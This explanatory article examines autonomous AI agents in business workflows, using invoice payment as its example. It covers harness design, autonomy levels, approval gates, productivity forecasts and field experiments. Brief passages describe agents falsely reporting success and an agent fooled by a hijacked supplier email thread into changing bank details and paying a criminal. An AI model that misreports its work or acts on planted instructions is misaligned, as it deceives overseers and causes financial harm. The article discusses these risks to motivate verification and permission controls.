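# Autonomous AI agents in business workflows: productivity gains, human control and the limits of full automation

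## What an autonomous agent does in a business workflow

An autonomous AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps, using software tools to gather information and take actions. Most agents that firms now buy or build run on a large language model, a program that takes in and produces text and is also the basis of chatbots. Unlike a chatbot, which only replies, an agent can query a database, correct a customer's record, message a supplier or make a bank transfer, then use the result to decide its next step.

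The idea of an agent is much older than language models. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, start from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. By this definition, even a thermostat is an agent. Language models have enabled agents to handle more kinds of input, including emails, scanned PDFs and half-completed forms.

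Much office work handles material of this sort in workflows, which are the ordered steps, people and systems a firm uses to complete a piece of business. A workflow is fully automated when it runs from trigger to result with no person approving, correcting or completing any step. People often confuse the question of how close agents can come to full automation with the question of how close a firm should let them come.

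### An example from accounts payable

Accounts payable is the part of a firm that pays its suppliers. When an invoice arrives, somebody checks that the firm knows the supplier and compares the invoice with the purchase order, which records what the firm agreed to buy and at what price. Many firms also compare both with the warehouse's record of what arrived, a check accountants call a three-way match. Somebody then resolves any differences and releases the payment.

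An agent might handle an invoice from receipt to payment. The invoice arrives by email for 110 boxes of filters at $180 a box, $19,800 in total. The purchase order is for 100 boxes, and the warehouse received 100. The agent writes to the supplier about the ten extra boxes on the invoice, gets back a corrected invoice for $18,000, and pays it.

Vendors and researchers describe the parts of this agent. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate agents for capturing invoices, validating them against orders and contracts, spotting duplicates and executing payments. A shipping product can do much less. The agent described in Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* monitors a mailbox, extracts the details from PDF invoices, identifies the supplier and proposes an accounting treatment for each line. It does not match invoices to purchase orders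 or look for anomalies. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, it produces only drafts and never posts an invoice without a person's explicit approval.

### The cycle of sensing and acting

The language model inside an agent produces only text. Other software, which engineers call the harness, turns that text into actions such as opening a mailbox or making a payment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) writes the whole system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment and U the user or institution that delegates authority to the agent. In the filter example, E includes the mailbox, the order database, the supplier file and the payment system, and U is the firm. A change to any of the four can change how the agent behaves, even if the model stays the same.

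*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic loop as perceiving, retrieving, planning, acting and observing. The harness first gives the model the current state of the task: the firm's instructions, the text of the invoice, perhaps the supplier's record. A language model does not by itself retain a record of last week's work, so the harness has to store earlier steps and past dealings with the supplier and fetch them when they matter. It also has to choose what to include, because the instructions, the retrieved records and the model's own reasoning must all fit within the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. If the harness leaves out a note that the supplier is in dispute with the firm, the model makes its decision without that information.

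Next the model proposes an action. For the filters, a sensible one is to look up the purchase order, which the model does by writing a structured request that names a tool and gives the order number. The model's freedom to choose an action depends partly on its instructions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for firms from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contrasts an agent that must follow a detailed operating procedure with one that may use its own judgment about how to finish the task.

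The harness then carries out the request if the agent's permissions allow it. IMDA separates permission to read from permission to write, so an agent might be able to read the supplier file but not change it. Microsoft gives its payables agent its own user identity, so that the audit trail shows what the agent did, and lets administrators define which data it may access and modify. Zhou and colleagues describe layered permissions, in which a company-wide rule on spending or data applies regardless of what an individual project has chosen. These controls sit outside the model, so a harness that enforces them properly will block a forbidden payment even if the model's reasoning leads it to request one.

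The tool returns a result, here an order for 100 boxes, and the harness adds it to the model's input for the next turn. The cycle repeats as the agent checks the warehouse record, writes to the supplier, reads the reply and pays.

An agent's loop can end when the agent reaches its goal or when it hands the case to a person because a rule or the agent itself flags it, which is called escalation. A loop can also run indefinitely and pile up costs, so production harnesses impose a maximum number of steps, a spending ceiling and a time limit, as Zhou and colleagues report. Because a model can report success when there has been none, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, treat verification as separate from the model and base it on evidence in the workspace. They cite a test in which an agent must send a text message on a phone, and the task counts as complete only when the message appears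 in the phone's message database. For the filters, the equivalent would be a confirmation from the bank.

Every part of the cycle can run as designed and still produce a bad result. *TRACE* (2026) examines the record of an agent processing a $45,000 invoice. The agent queried the supplier table and found that the supplier was approved and low-risk. The same row flagged this supplier's invoices as requiring a procurement review. The agent ignored the flag because its operating procedure did not tell it to check that field for invoices under $50,000. The firm's current policy required a review above $25,000, but nobody had updated the procedure. In a second query, the agent found a purchase order for the right amount and concluded that the invoice matched, even though procurement's approval was still pending.

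### Rules, advice and action

Firms automated invoice processing long before language models, mostly with fixed rules. A programmer sets the steps in advance, such as reading the total from a particular box on the form, comparing it with the order and paying if the two match. Such a system is cheap to run and predictable, but it handles badly anything its programmer did not foresee. In their review *Emergence of Agentic AI*, Haque, Ridoy and colleagues (2026) conclude that traditional AI works on static tasks where the input varies little. A clerk has to process an invoice that arrives in a new layout, or one that counts filters by the pallet when the order counts them by the box.

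An assistant built on a language model can usually read an unusual invoice, explain the discrepancy and draft an email to the supplier. A person then decides what to do and does it.

An agent reads an unusual invoice and acts on what it finds. Microsoft says that nobody hardcodes the steps of its payables agent. The agent works through the accounting program's pages much as an employee would, choosing each step based on what is on the page. If the program rejects an entry, the agent can read the error message and try a correction. An agent can therefore get past an exception that would halt a fixed script, but nobody has specified in advance exactly what it will do.

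Suppose the corrected invoice for the filters shows a different bank account from the one in the supplier file. The supplier may have changed banks, but a new account is also a sign of a common fraud in which criminals pose as a supplier, often using an email address that closely resembles the real one, and ask for future payments to go elsewhere. Americans call this business email compromise, and IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, put losses from it at $3 billion in 2025. *Mandate fraud*, advice from the British police reporting service Report Fraud, tells firms to contact the supplier through verified details and to let only designated employees change payment arrangements. NHS National Services Scotland adds that staff should use the contact details they already hold, never those on the change request, and that a line manager should review the check before authorising the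 change.

Rule-based automation does what its programmer specified. If an invoice lists a different bank account from the one on file, a script that compares the two puts the invoice in a queue for a clerk. A script that always pays the account on file happens to avoid the fraud if the change is fraudulent, but sends the money to the old account if the change is genuine. A script that copies the account number from the invoice into the payment order pays the new account even if it belongs to a criminal.

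With an assistant, a person has to send the money. The assistant may point out the new number and suggest a phone call, or it may miss the change or wrongly call it routine. Its mistake can mislead the clerk, but the clerk still has a chance to call before paying.

The agent is already corresponding with the supplier about the ten missing boxes, so the obvious next step is to ask about the account in the same thread. If a criminal controls that thread, the reply confirms the new number. The agent treats the reply like any other result, updates the supplier file, finds that it now matches the invoice, and pays. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from engineers at ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that once agents execute workflows, their failures take the form of unwanted actions rather than bad advice. This also changes when a person can still step in.

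A firm can deny its agent write access to bank details or instruct it to escalate every change of account. Similarly, Microsoft's agent can create a record for a new supplier, but the record starts out blocked and the agent cannot approve it. Microsoft says it set this limit because firms usually approve a supplier's bank account by calling the supplier's finance department, and in many places they need that call to pass an audit.

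### A scale of autonomy

For decades, engineers have used levels to describe how work is divided between people and machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea vehicles to the levels now used for self-driving cars. Four levels are enough for a business workflow for now.

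| Setting | What the agent does | What people do | The $18,000 payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Prepares the work and commits to nothing | Take every consequential step themselves | The agent fills in the payment order; a clerk checks it and pays |
| Acting with approval | Proposes an action, waits, then carries it out | Approve or refuse | The agent queues the payment; a clerk agrees; the agent pays |
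| Acting under watch | Acts without waiting | Watch, and stop the agent if something looks wrong | The agent pays while a clerk follows its work on a screen |
| Acting alone | Acts from trigger to result | Set goals and limits beforehand; perhaps read the logs later | The agent pays, and nobody looks unless the supplier complains |

An agent that acts with approval has a *human in the loop*, who must approve an action before it happens. The point at which the agent waits for that decision is called an approval gate. An agent that acts under watch has a *human on the loop*, who watches it act by itself and can stop it. If the person does nothing, a payment waits when the human is in the loop but goes through when the human is on the loop.

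Published scales divide autonomy differently, so "level 3" means little unless the scale is named. Feng and colleagues name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the consultant level, the user gives feedback and direction while the agent does most of the work. Zheng and colleagues also have five levels. At their third, the agent carries out several steps under supervision, either with a person's approval or only if someone can reverse the action or limit its effects. That level covers two rows of the table above. The observer level of Feng and colleagues also spans two rows, since the user can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. A firm comparing products will learn more by asking what its staff would have to do, and when.

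Most workflows will mix the settings. IMDA gives the example of an agent that needs approval only at critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. Zhou and colleagues describe triggers that halt an otherwise independent agent when an action involves sensitive data or cannot be undone, or when confidence falls below a threshold. The payables agent could look up orders on its own, pay small invoices while a person monitors it, and wait for approval on large ones.

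### Autonomy as a setting

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is separate from its capability, and define autonomy as the extent to which the agent is designed to operate without user involvement. In their example, a user asks an agent for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The request, model, tools and computer are the same at all five levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the user plans the research, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises what the user opens. At the highest, the agent searches, analyses data and delivers a finished report, and the user can only watch or shut the agent down.

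They also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which in practice depends heavily on the tools an agent can use. An agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has many powerful tools but keeps stopping for feedback has low autonomy and high agency. A finance department therefore has to decide separately what the agent can access and when it must ask for feedback.

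Zheng and colleagues report two systems at ExxonMobil that the company deliberately gives less autonomy than they can technically handle. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. The researchers judge that it could do this through several steps unsupervised, but a person approves its consequential repairs because a badly chosen one can corrupt other data downstream. They add that the company could restrict the same system to giving advice without reassessing its capability. The other system helps engineers who must review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act under supervision but only advises, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. The company's own staff describe both cases, and the paper does not measure whether the restrictions prevented any losses. The two cases show that a large company can set autonomy separately from capability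 in systems it uses.

Capability still matters because it can set an upper limit on an agent's autonomy. In the ExxonMobil scheme, an assessment of what the system can do determines the highest level of autonomy that reviewers may consider. They then choose a level at or below it, based on the risk and how easily somebody could reverse a mistake. Feng and colleagues propose finding such a limit by experiment. The agent first attempts a task without help, and if it falls short of the required success rate, testers add a little more human involvement each round until it passes. Nothing technical forces a firm to respect the result, and as Zhu and Cai point out, somebody can give a weak model broad credentials.

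The setting can also change after a firm has installed the agent. Some steps in the process for Microsoft's payables agent were compulsory in the public preview, but Microsoft intends to make them optional eventually, depending on configuration.

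## Why agents are expected to automate corporate work

A firm that makes an approval optional gives up a check on the agent, so it needs a reason to do so. Advocates say agents can reduce the labour each case requires, handle many cases at once, respond to events immediately, and work overnight. Agents may also let a firm redesign a process it built around its clerks.

### What an agent could save in accounts payable

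Suppose a clerk spends 15 minutes on an ordinary invoice, mostly opening the document, typing in the details, finding the order and comparing the two. At 2,000 invoices a month, that is 500 hours of work. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, estimated that using Claude cuts the time needed to write invoices, memos and similar documents by 87%. Writing an invoice is different from checking one, but if the same saving held, the clerk would need about two minutes per invoice, or 65 hours a month. At $30 an hour, the firm would save roughly $6.50 on each invoice.

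Invoices also tend to arrive in bunches. If 600 come in over the last two days of the month, three clerks who each handle four an hour need 50 hours to clear them, more than six working days. The firm could instead run twenty copies of the agent for an afternoon and then shut them down. Several agents can also split the work on a single invoice. The consultancy Deloitte distinguishes steps in a workflow that need another agent's output from steps that agents can do in parallel. One agent could search for duplicates of the filter invoice while another compares it with the warehouse record, but the agent that releases the payment would have to wait for both.

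The clerk's 15 minutes of work may be spread over two weeks. The clerk notices the ten extra boxes on a Tuesday and writes to the supplier, the supplier replies on Thursday, and the clerk, busy with other invoices, opens the reply the following Wednesday. An agent can read it within seconds and carry on. The faster response saves no labour, but it can save money because some suppliers give a discount, say 2%, to customers who pay within ten days. On the $18,000 invoice that would be $360, or about 55 times the saving in the clerk's time. But the agent can't make the supplier reply faster, and if it needs a manager's approval, the invoice goes back into a queue.

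A clerk who works 40 hours a week is unavailable for the other 128. If the firm is in Chicago and its filter supplier is in Taiwan, their office hours barely overlap, and each question can take a day to answer. An agent can answer at two in the morning, but it can pay the supplier at that hour only if the firm lets it act without the manager's approval.

Redesigning the process could bring larger gains, but they are harder to estimate. The firm currently discovers mismatches between the order, the delivery and the supplier's bill only when the invoice arrives. An agent could compare the order with the delivery on the day the filters reach the warehouse and tell the supplier to bill for 100 boxes instead of 110. With suppliers it trusts, the firm might stop waiting for invoices and pay from the warehouse record. Anthropic points out that electrification, computing and the internet transformed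 productivity more by leading firms to reorganise production than by speeding up old tasks. That is a reason to expect something similar from agents, but Anthropic concedes that its method cannot predict which changes firms will make or how quickly.

### Potential, forecasts and survey answers

The best-known figures for corporate work as a whole measure quite different things, and most of them come from companies with something to sell.

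Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Agents, robots, and us* that existing technology could in theory automate activities that take up about 57% of US working hours. The study was published by the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consultancy that sells advice on adopting such technology. The estimate assumes that cost and the effort of installation are no obstacle. It covers robots as well as software, and it uses "agents" for any machine that automates non-physical work, whether or not it uses AI. The 57% therefore includes work that an old-fashioned script could do, such as typing in invoices, as well as work that only a new agent could do. Yee and colleagues say that they are not forecasting job losses and that adoption may take decades.

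They also expect about $2.9 trillion of economic value to be within reach in the United States by 2030. This forecast assumes that firms prepare their staff and redesign whole workflows, not just individual tasks, so it doesn't apply to firms that add agents to an unchanged process.

Deloitte, which also sells advice, averaged projections from seven outside research reports to forecast worldwide sales of autonomous agents of $8.5 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2030. It adds that the 2030 figure could reach $45 billion if firms get better at coordinating several agents, because they would cancel fewer projects. These forecasts measure spending rather than productivity, and spending would grow just as much if the agents turned out to be a waste of money. In Deloitte's own survey of nearly 550 US business leaders, about 45% expected basic automation to give them the return they wanted within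 three years, but only 12% expected the same from basic automation combined with agents.

Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index report* (2026) rests partly on a survey of opinions about AI among 20,000 workers in ten countries, all of whom already used it. Of these, 66% said AI let them spend more time on high-value work, and 58% said they were producing work they could not have produced a year earlier. The sample leaves out anyone who had tried AI and given up, and the answers cannot show whether employers got more done. Microsoft also found that culture, management support and other features of the organisation accounted for twice as much of the reported benefit as individual effort did. Microsoft, which sells agents, including the payables agent, takes this as a reason for firms to redesign work around them.

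None of these sources measures how much more a firm produces after it installs agents. Economists who want an economy-wide figure have to build it up from individual tasks.

### From saved minutes to economic growth

The usual method is a result called Hulten's theorem, after the economist Charles Hulten. For small improvements it comes down to a sum:

productivity gain ≈ s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … + sₙcₙ

Each *s* is one task's share of total costs, and each *c* is the fraction by which AI cuts the cost of that task. Tasks that AI does not affect add nothing.

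How much a firm saves by automating a task depends on the task's share of total costs as well as on how much an agent cuts the cost of that task. A hypothetical firm spends $100 million a year. Invoice handling makes up 0.5% of its costs, so an agent that cuts this by 60% saves 0.3% of the total. Customer service makes up 4%, so a 25% cut saves 1%. Contract drafting makes up 1%, so a 40% cut saves 0.4%. Together these cuts save 1.7%, and the firm can produce the same output for $98.3 million. Even if the agent handled every invoice for nothing, the firm would save only 0.5% of its costs, half of what it saves on customer service.

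In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the MIT economist Acemoglu (2025) applied a version of this formula to the whole economy. He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the efficiency with which an economy turns labour and capital into output, by only about 0.06 percentage points a year over a decade. He first circulated the paper in 2024, before firms had capable agents.

Anthropic used the same theorem as Acemoglu and got a much bigger estimate. It had Claude read 100,000 anonymised conversations and estimate, for each, how long a professional would have needed alone and how long the person took with Claude's help. It then weighted each task by its share of an occupation's working time and by that occupation's share of all US wages. It counted the gain from tasks missing from the sample as zero. Anthropic also assumed that the whole economy would adopt AI within ten years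 and that the models would not improve during that time. On these assumptions, labour productivity, or output per hour worked, would grow by an extra 1.8% a year, roughly doubling its recent rate. Multiplying by labour's share of income, which Anthropic puts at 0.64, gives about 1.1% a year for total factor productivity, some 18 times Acemoglu's figure.

Adhikari (2026), in *The AI Productivity Gap*, a post on a personal blog, sets out Acemoglu's inputs, which can be compared with Anthropic's.

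| Input | Acemoglu | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can speed up, as a share of wages | 18–19% | About 11%, working back from the result |
| How many of those tasks firms use AI for | About a quarter | All of them, within ten years |
| Time saved on each task | About 27% | About 80% |
| Where the time saving comes from | Two experiments of 2022–2023 | Claude's estimates from chats |

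The gap between the two studies seems to come partly from the share of wages each one counts, which is about 11% for Anthropic and about 4.6% for Acemoglu. Adhikari puts the share at 18–20% in both and attributes the gap almost entirely to the time saved per task. Anthropic's share can be calculated from its estimate of an extra 1.8% a year, or roughly 18% over a decade. Saving 80% of the time makes a task five times as fast, which Anthropic counts as the natural logarithm of 5, or about 1.61, and 18% divided by 1.61 is about 11%. Acemoglu starts from a larger share but gets 4.6% because he judges that firms will find AI worth its cost for only about a quarter of those tasks.

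Anthropic therefore applies its savings to about 2.4 times as much work as Acemoglu does, entirely because it assumes that firms will use AI wherever it helps. It also assumes that AI saves about three times as much time on each task. Anthropic's formula uses a logarithm, which counts an 80% saving as 1.61, while Acemoglu's simpler formula would count it as 0.80, so the logarithm roughly doubles the effect. Adhikari notes that the simpler formula is accurate for small savings but understates large ones, so Anthropic's formula is the better choice if the 80% is right. The three differences multiply to about 14, which accounts for most of the gap.

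There are good reasons to doubt the 80% saving. Acemoglu averaged one experiment in which professional writers finished about 40% faster with AI and another in which call-centre workers resolved 14% more problems per hour. Researchers chose the tasks in those experiments, whereas people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well. Anthropic also relied on Claude to judge how much time Claude had saved. When Anthropic tested it on 1,000 software tasks with recorded durations, Claude's estimates were only slightly less accurate than the developers' own. But the test could not show how long people spend checking and correcting Claude's work after they close the chat, and Anthropic says its estimate leaves this time out. If the true saving were 40%, the same calculation would give an extra 0.6% a year instead of 1.8%.

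However, Acemoglu's experiments tested models that are now several generations old, so his figure is a poor guide to what current models can do, even if he is right about how slowly firms will adopt them.

### Work that fails and work that nobody hands over

Both calculations depend on firms actually using AI for the tasks it can do, and on AI doing them reliably. Anthropic's November estimate gave Claude full credit for every task in the sample, regardless of the quality of its answers.

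Anthropic (2026) revised the estimate two months later by having Claude judge how often each kind of task succeeded and multiplying the time saved by the success rate. This lowered the estimated extra growth in labour productivity from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 based on chats, and to 1.0 based on requests that customers' own software sends straight to the model. Those requests are closer to what an agent in accounts payable would generate. Claude did worse on the longer ones, succeeding on about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take five hours or more. Anthropic then allowed for parts of a job that AI does not speed up and that hold back the rest, which lowered the estimates to 0.8 points for chats and 0.6 for software requests. Converted to total factor productivity, even the 0.6 estimate is about six times Acemoglu's figure.

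The revised numbers still depend on some fairly arbitrary choices. In a new sample of a million conversations, Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times, because that minimum reproduced its earlier estimate of 1.8 points a year. With a minimum of 15, the unadjusted estimate would have been about 5 points a year.

Multiplying the time saved by the success rate counts a failure as a task on which nobody saved any time. That is about right for drafts, since a clerk who gets a useless one throws it away and starts again. But an agent that pays invoices can pay the wrong account. If the firm never recovers an $18,000 payment, it loses the labour savings on nearly 2,800 invoices, more than a month's work for the whole department. Success rates also leave out the work of finding the failures. If the agent gets 95 invoices in 100 right, somebody still has to find the other five,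 which may mean checking all 100 unless the agent can flag them.

Advocates reply that all of this describes models that will soon be out of date. Anthropic's January data came from November 2025, before it released Claude Opus 4.5, and the company argues that reliability on long tasks will keep improving. The length of task that models complete at a given success rate, known as the time horizon, has grown quickly. Anthropic has suggested that its original 1.8% figure may be roughly a lower bound as models improve, though it admits that uneven adoption could limit the gains in the short term.

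Advocates can add that both estimates count only the labour saved on existing tasks. They leave out the gains when an agent clears the month-end backlog in an afternoon, earns the early-payment discount or makes the invoice unnecessary. This seems right, and it is the best reason to think an estimate based on chats could be too low for agents. But these gains are still hypothetical, and most of them require the agent to act without waiting for anyone, which is also when its errors do the most damage.

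How much firms will use AI depends on more than its capability. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model three paths to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), people on this path use AI for 4% of tasks by 2030, close to the share Acemoglu expected within a decade. On the middle path, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly by itself, and the economy grows at twice its normal rate. On the extreme path, AI does almost all knowledge work, growth reaches 15% a year, and unemployment rises well above the level of an ordinary recession.

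Anthropic does not say which of its three scenarios for the AI economy is most likely. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that the company's co-founder Jack Clark expects the technology to improve very fast but to spread through the economy more slowly than most people assume. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas are more sceptical and dismiss predictions of double-digit growth within the next decade. Moll argues that such growth would require automation to spread far faster than it ever has, and people to keep buying more of whatever AI makes cheap. He suspects that people in the industry extrapolate from what they see in their own field. Software firms may well be a misleading sample. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Nolan that apart from coding agents, AI companies have yet to build a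 product that meaningfully raises productivity for most office workers.

Few firms were using agents by the end of 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 88% of the organisations surveyed used AI in some form, but in nearly every business function, fewer than 10% were deploying agents. Anthropic's economists told Axios that the next year or two could show which path the economy is on, although unrelated economic shocks could obscure the early signs.

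## Measured effects on individual tasks and workers

Acemoglu's and Anthropic's growth estimates both depend on how much time AI saves on each task. Researchers have measured this in experiments, several of them inside firms. In the best ones, they give AI to randomly chosen workers or allow it on randomly chosen tasks, so that the work done with AI and the work done without it are otherwise alike.

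In most of these experiments, the AI advises a person who then does the work. Researchers have tested autonomous AI mainly in job interviews and programming, and in both cases people made the final decision.

### Customer service

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied technical-support staff at a call centre who had an assistant based on GPT, a language model from OpenAI. The assistant advised the staff, who answered the customers themselves. Problems resolved per hour rose by 14%, the figure Acemoglu uses, and less skilled and less experienced staff gained most.

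*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 customer-service workers, while another 3,045 worked without it, all with less than a year in the job. When a customer opened a chat about a refund or a late delivery, the assistant drafted a diagnosis of the problem and a possible solution. The worker could send the draft with one click, edit it or ignore it.

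Workers with access to the assistant identified the customer's problem 8.2% faster, but the whole chat became only 1.1% shorter, or 5.7 seconds out of nearly eight minutes. Workers often need a seller or another system to approve a solution, and a quicker diagnosis doesn't speed that up. Customers' ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale.

These figures understate the effect of using the drafts, because workers used one in only about 22% of chats. Ni and colleagues therefore scale up the effect of having access, and estimate that a worker who went from never using the drafts to always using them would identify problems 32.3% faster, finish chats 4.2% faster and raise ratings by 0.184 points. This estimate applies to workers who used the drafts when given access, so it may not hold for those who ignored them.

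Neither having access to the assistant nor using it changed how often customers came back within three days with the same problem, which happened after 38% of chats. The assistant helped workers understand and answer customers, but Alibaba's rules on what workers could offer stayed the same, so workers still refused refunds that the rules did not allow, though they did so a little sooner.

The gains went mostly to the workers with the lowest ratings before the experiment. In the bottom fifth, access to the assistant shortened chats by 5.9% and raised ratings by 0.81 points. In the top fifth, ratings fell by 0.28 points and slightly more customers came back. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted the routines of the best workers, who handle several chats at once. When these workers used it, they spent longer in other chats and took 8.6% longer to reply. The experiment did not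 randomise how workers divided their attention, so this explanation is tentative.

The rating effects for the bottom and top fifths also look very large next to the average of 0.042. Even without help, workers tend to do better after an unusually bad month and worse after an unusually good one. This drift will exaggerate both the gain at the bottom and the loss at the top unless the comparison with workers in the same fifth who had no AI removes it completely.

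### Consultants, analysts and managers

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, most of them recruited through an online research platform, to work with either no AI or one of thirteen language models. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report and evaluating vendor contracts. The AI only gave advice through a chat window, and the person produced and submitted the work.

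Merali measured speed and quality together as earnings per minute. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable answer and another $15 if experienced professionals graded it at least five out of seven. Average total earnings rose 146%, from $0.73 a minute without AI to $1.79 with it. About half of the rise came from faster work and half from better grades. However, the average grade only went from 3.32 to 3.91, and a smaller bonus would have produced a smaller rise in earnings.

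The gain also depended on the type of task. Merali calls a task agentic when a person must take several steps with outside tools to complete it. One example is making a Gantt chart, a bar chart of a project's schedule, in a spreadsheet program and then emailing it. Another is extracting information from several PDFs of more than 100 pages and running statistical tests on it. Non-agentic tasks consist mainly of analysis, interpretation and writing.

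AI raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on non-agentic tasks but by only $0.34 on agentic ones. The $0.34 gain could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.46). The p-value implies a 95% range from a loss of about $0.55 a minute to a gain of about $1.25, so the experiment does not rule out a useful gain. The evidence that AI helped less on agentic tasks is stronger, but it only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.043).

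"Agentic" here describes the task, not the AI. The models read and wrote text and had little access to tools, so the person had to open the spreadsheet, build the chart and send the email. An agent that could operate those programs might have done much better, and Merali acknowledges that the design may underestimate current models for this reason. A firm can conclude that a chatbot may not help its staff much with work that consists largely of operating other software, but it can't conclude much about agents.

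Merali also found that each year of progress in the models cut the time people needed by about 8%. The models' unaided answers kept getting better, but the quality of what people submitted did not improve with newer models. Merali attributes this to people stopping once the work seems good enough. If so, a person who reviews and submits an AI's work can limit its quality as well as catch its mistakes.

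### An agent that conducts job interviews

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied an agent that carries out a whole step of a workflow. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits for other firms and was filling entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The experiment randomly assigned applicants who passed an initial screening to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent told applicants it was an AI, followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, and could tailor its follow-up questions to each applicant's answers.

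The agent interviewed applicants on its own. A recruiter then reviewed each conversation and the applicant's standardised test score and decided whether to make an offer, a step known in business workflows as an approval gate.

Of the 70,884 applications the company received, 67,056 entered the experiment, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment. The main results compare the 53,660 that went directly to either a human or the AI agent. Recruiters made offers to 8.70% of applicants interviewed by a human and 9.73% of those interviewed by the agent, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month.

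Recruiters made more offers after AI interviews, apparently without lowering their standards. They gave those applicants higher interview scores, mostly by awarding fewer low scores and more medium ones. If they had been more lenient, the people they hired should have done worse. However, among applicants who accepted an offer, those the agent had interviewed were about 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to be employed a month later. In the latest version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the hired workers were no less productive.

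The researchers attribute the result partly to consistency. The AI agent covered more topics on average, and 42% of its interviews counted as comprehensive, compared with 39% of those by humans. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally, though they found the agent less natural and were less likely to report gender discrimination when it interviewed them. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical difficulties in 7% of cases.

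The agent saves recruiters from conducting interviews, but eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that they needed about twice as long to review an AI interview as a human-led one. This is probably because a recruiter who has just interviewed somebody already knows what the person said. The 12% rise in offers does not mean a 12% saving in labour. The company supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position there after the study ended.

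Two further field experiments, at a different recruitment platform, also favour AI interviews. In *Better Together* (2025), recruiters drew up shortlists either from CVs alone or with information from an AI interview. Human interviewers, who did not know which method had been used, passed candidates shortlisted with AI interviews more often, by 17.5 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in the other. Both estimates are imprecise, and the 20-point difference is not statistically significant at conventional levels. The AI interviews also shifted some of the screening effort from the platform's clients to applicants, and 75% of the candidates invited to one never completed it.

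### Software development

Much of the remaining evidence on agents comes from programming, where the earlier studies were of assistants. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three experiments covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. A random subset received a tool that suggested code while they typed. These developers completed 26% more tasks than the others, though the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between 6% and 46%.

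Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, got the opposite result in a smaller experiment. Working at METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, they recruited 16 experienced developers who had each contributed to a large open-source project, for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

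Most of the developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent that can search files, edit them and run commands. The developers decided when to use it and remained responsible for the code, so the experiment covered both AI advice and agent actions under close human supervision.

In an experiment, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

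Screen recordings showed that the developers spent less time writing code, researching and testing, but that writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output took more time than this saved, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*. The developers accepted only 44% of the code the AI generated, according to *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how developers use coding agents.

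This result is out of date as a measure of speed. The tools are several generations old, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first experiment, AI cut task time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase, so both intervals include zero.

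METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI probably helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged people from taking part. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

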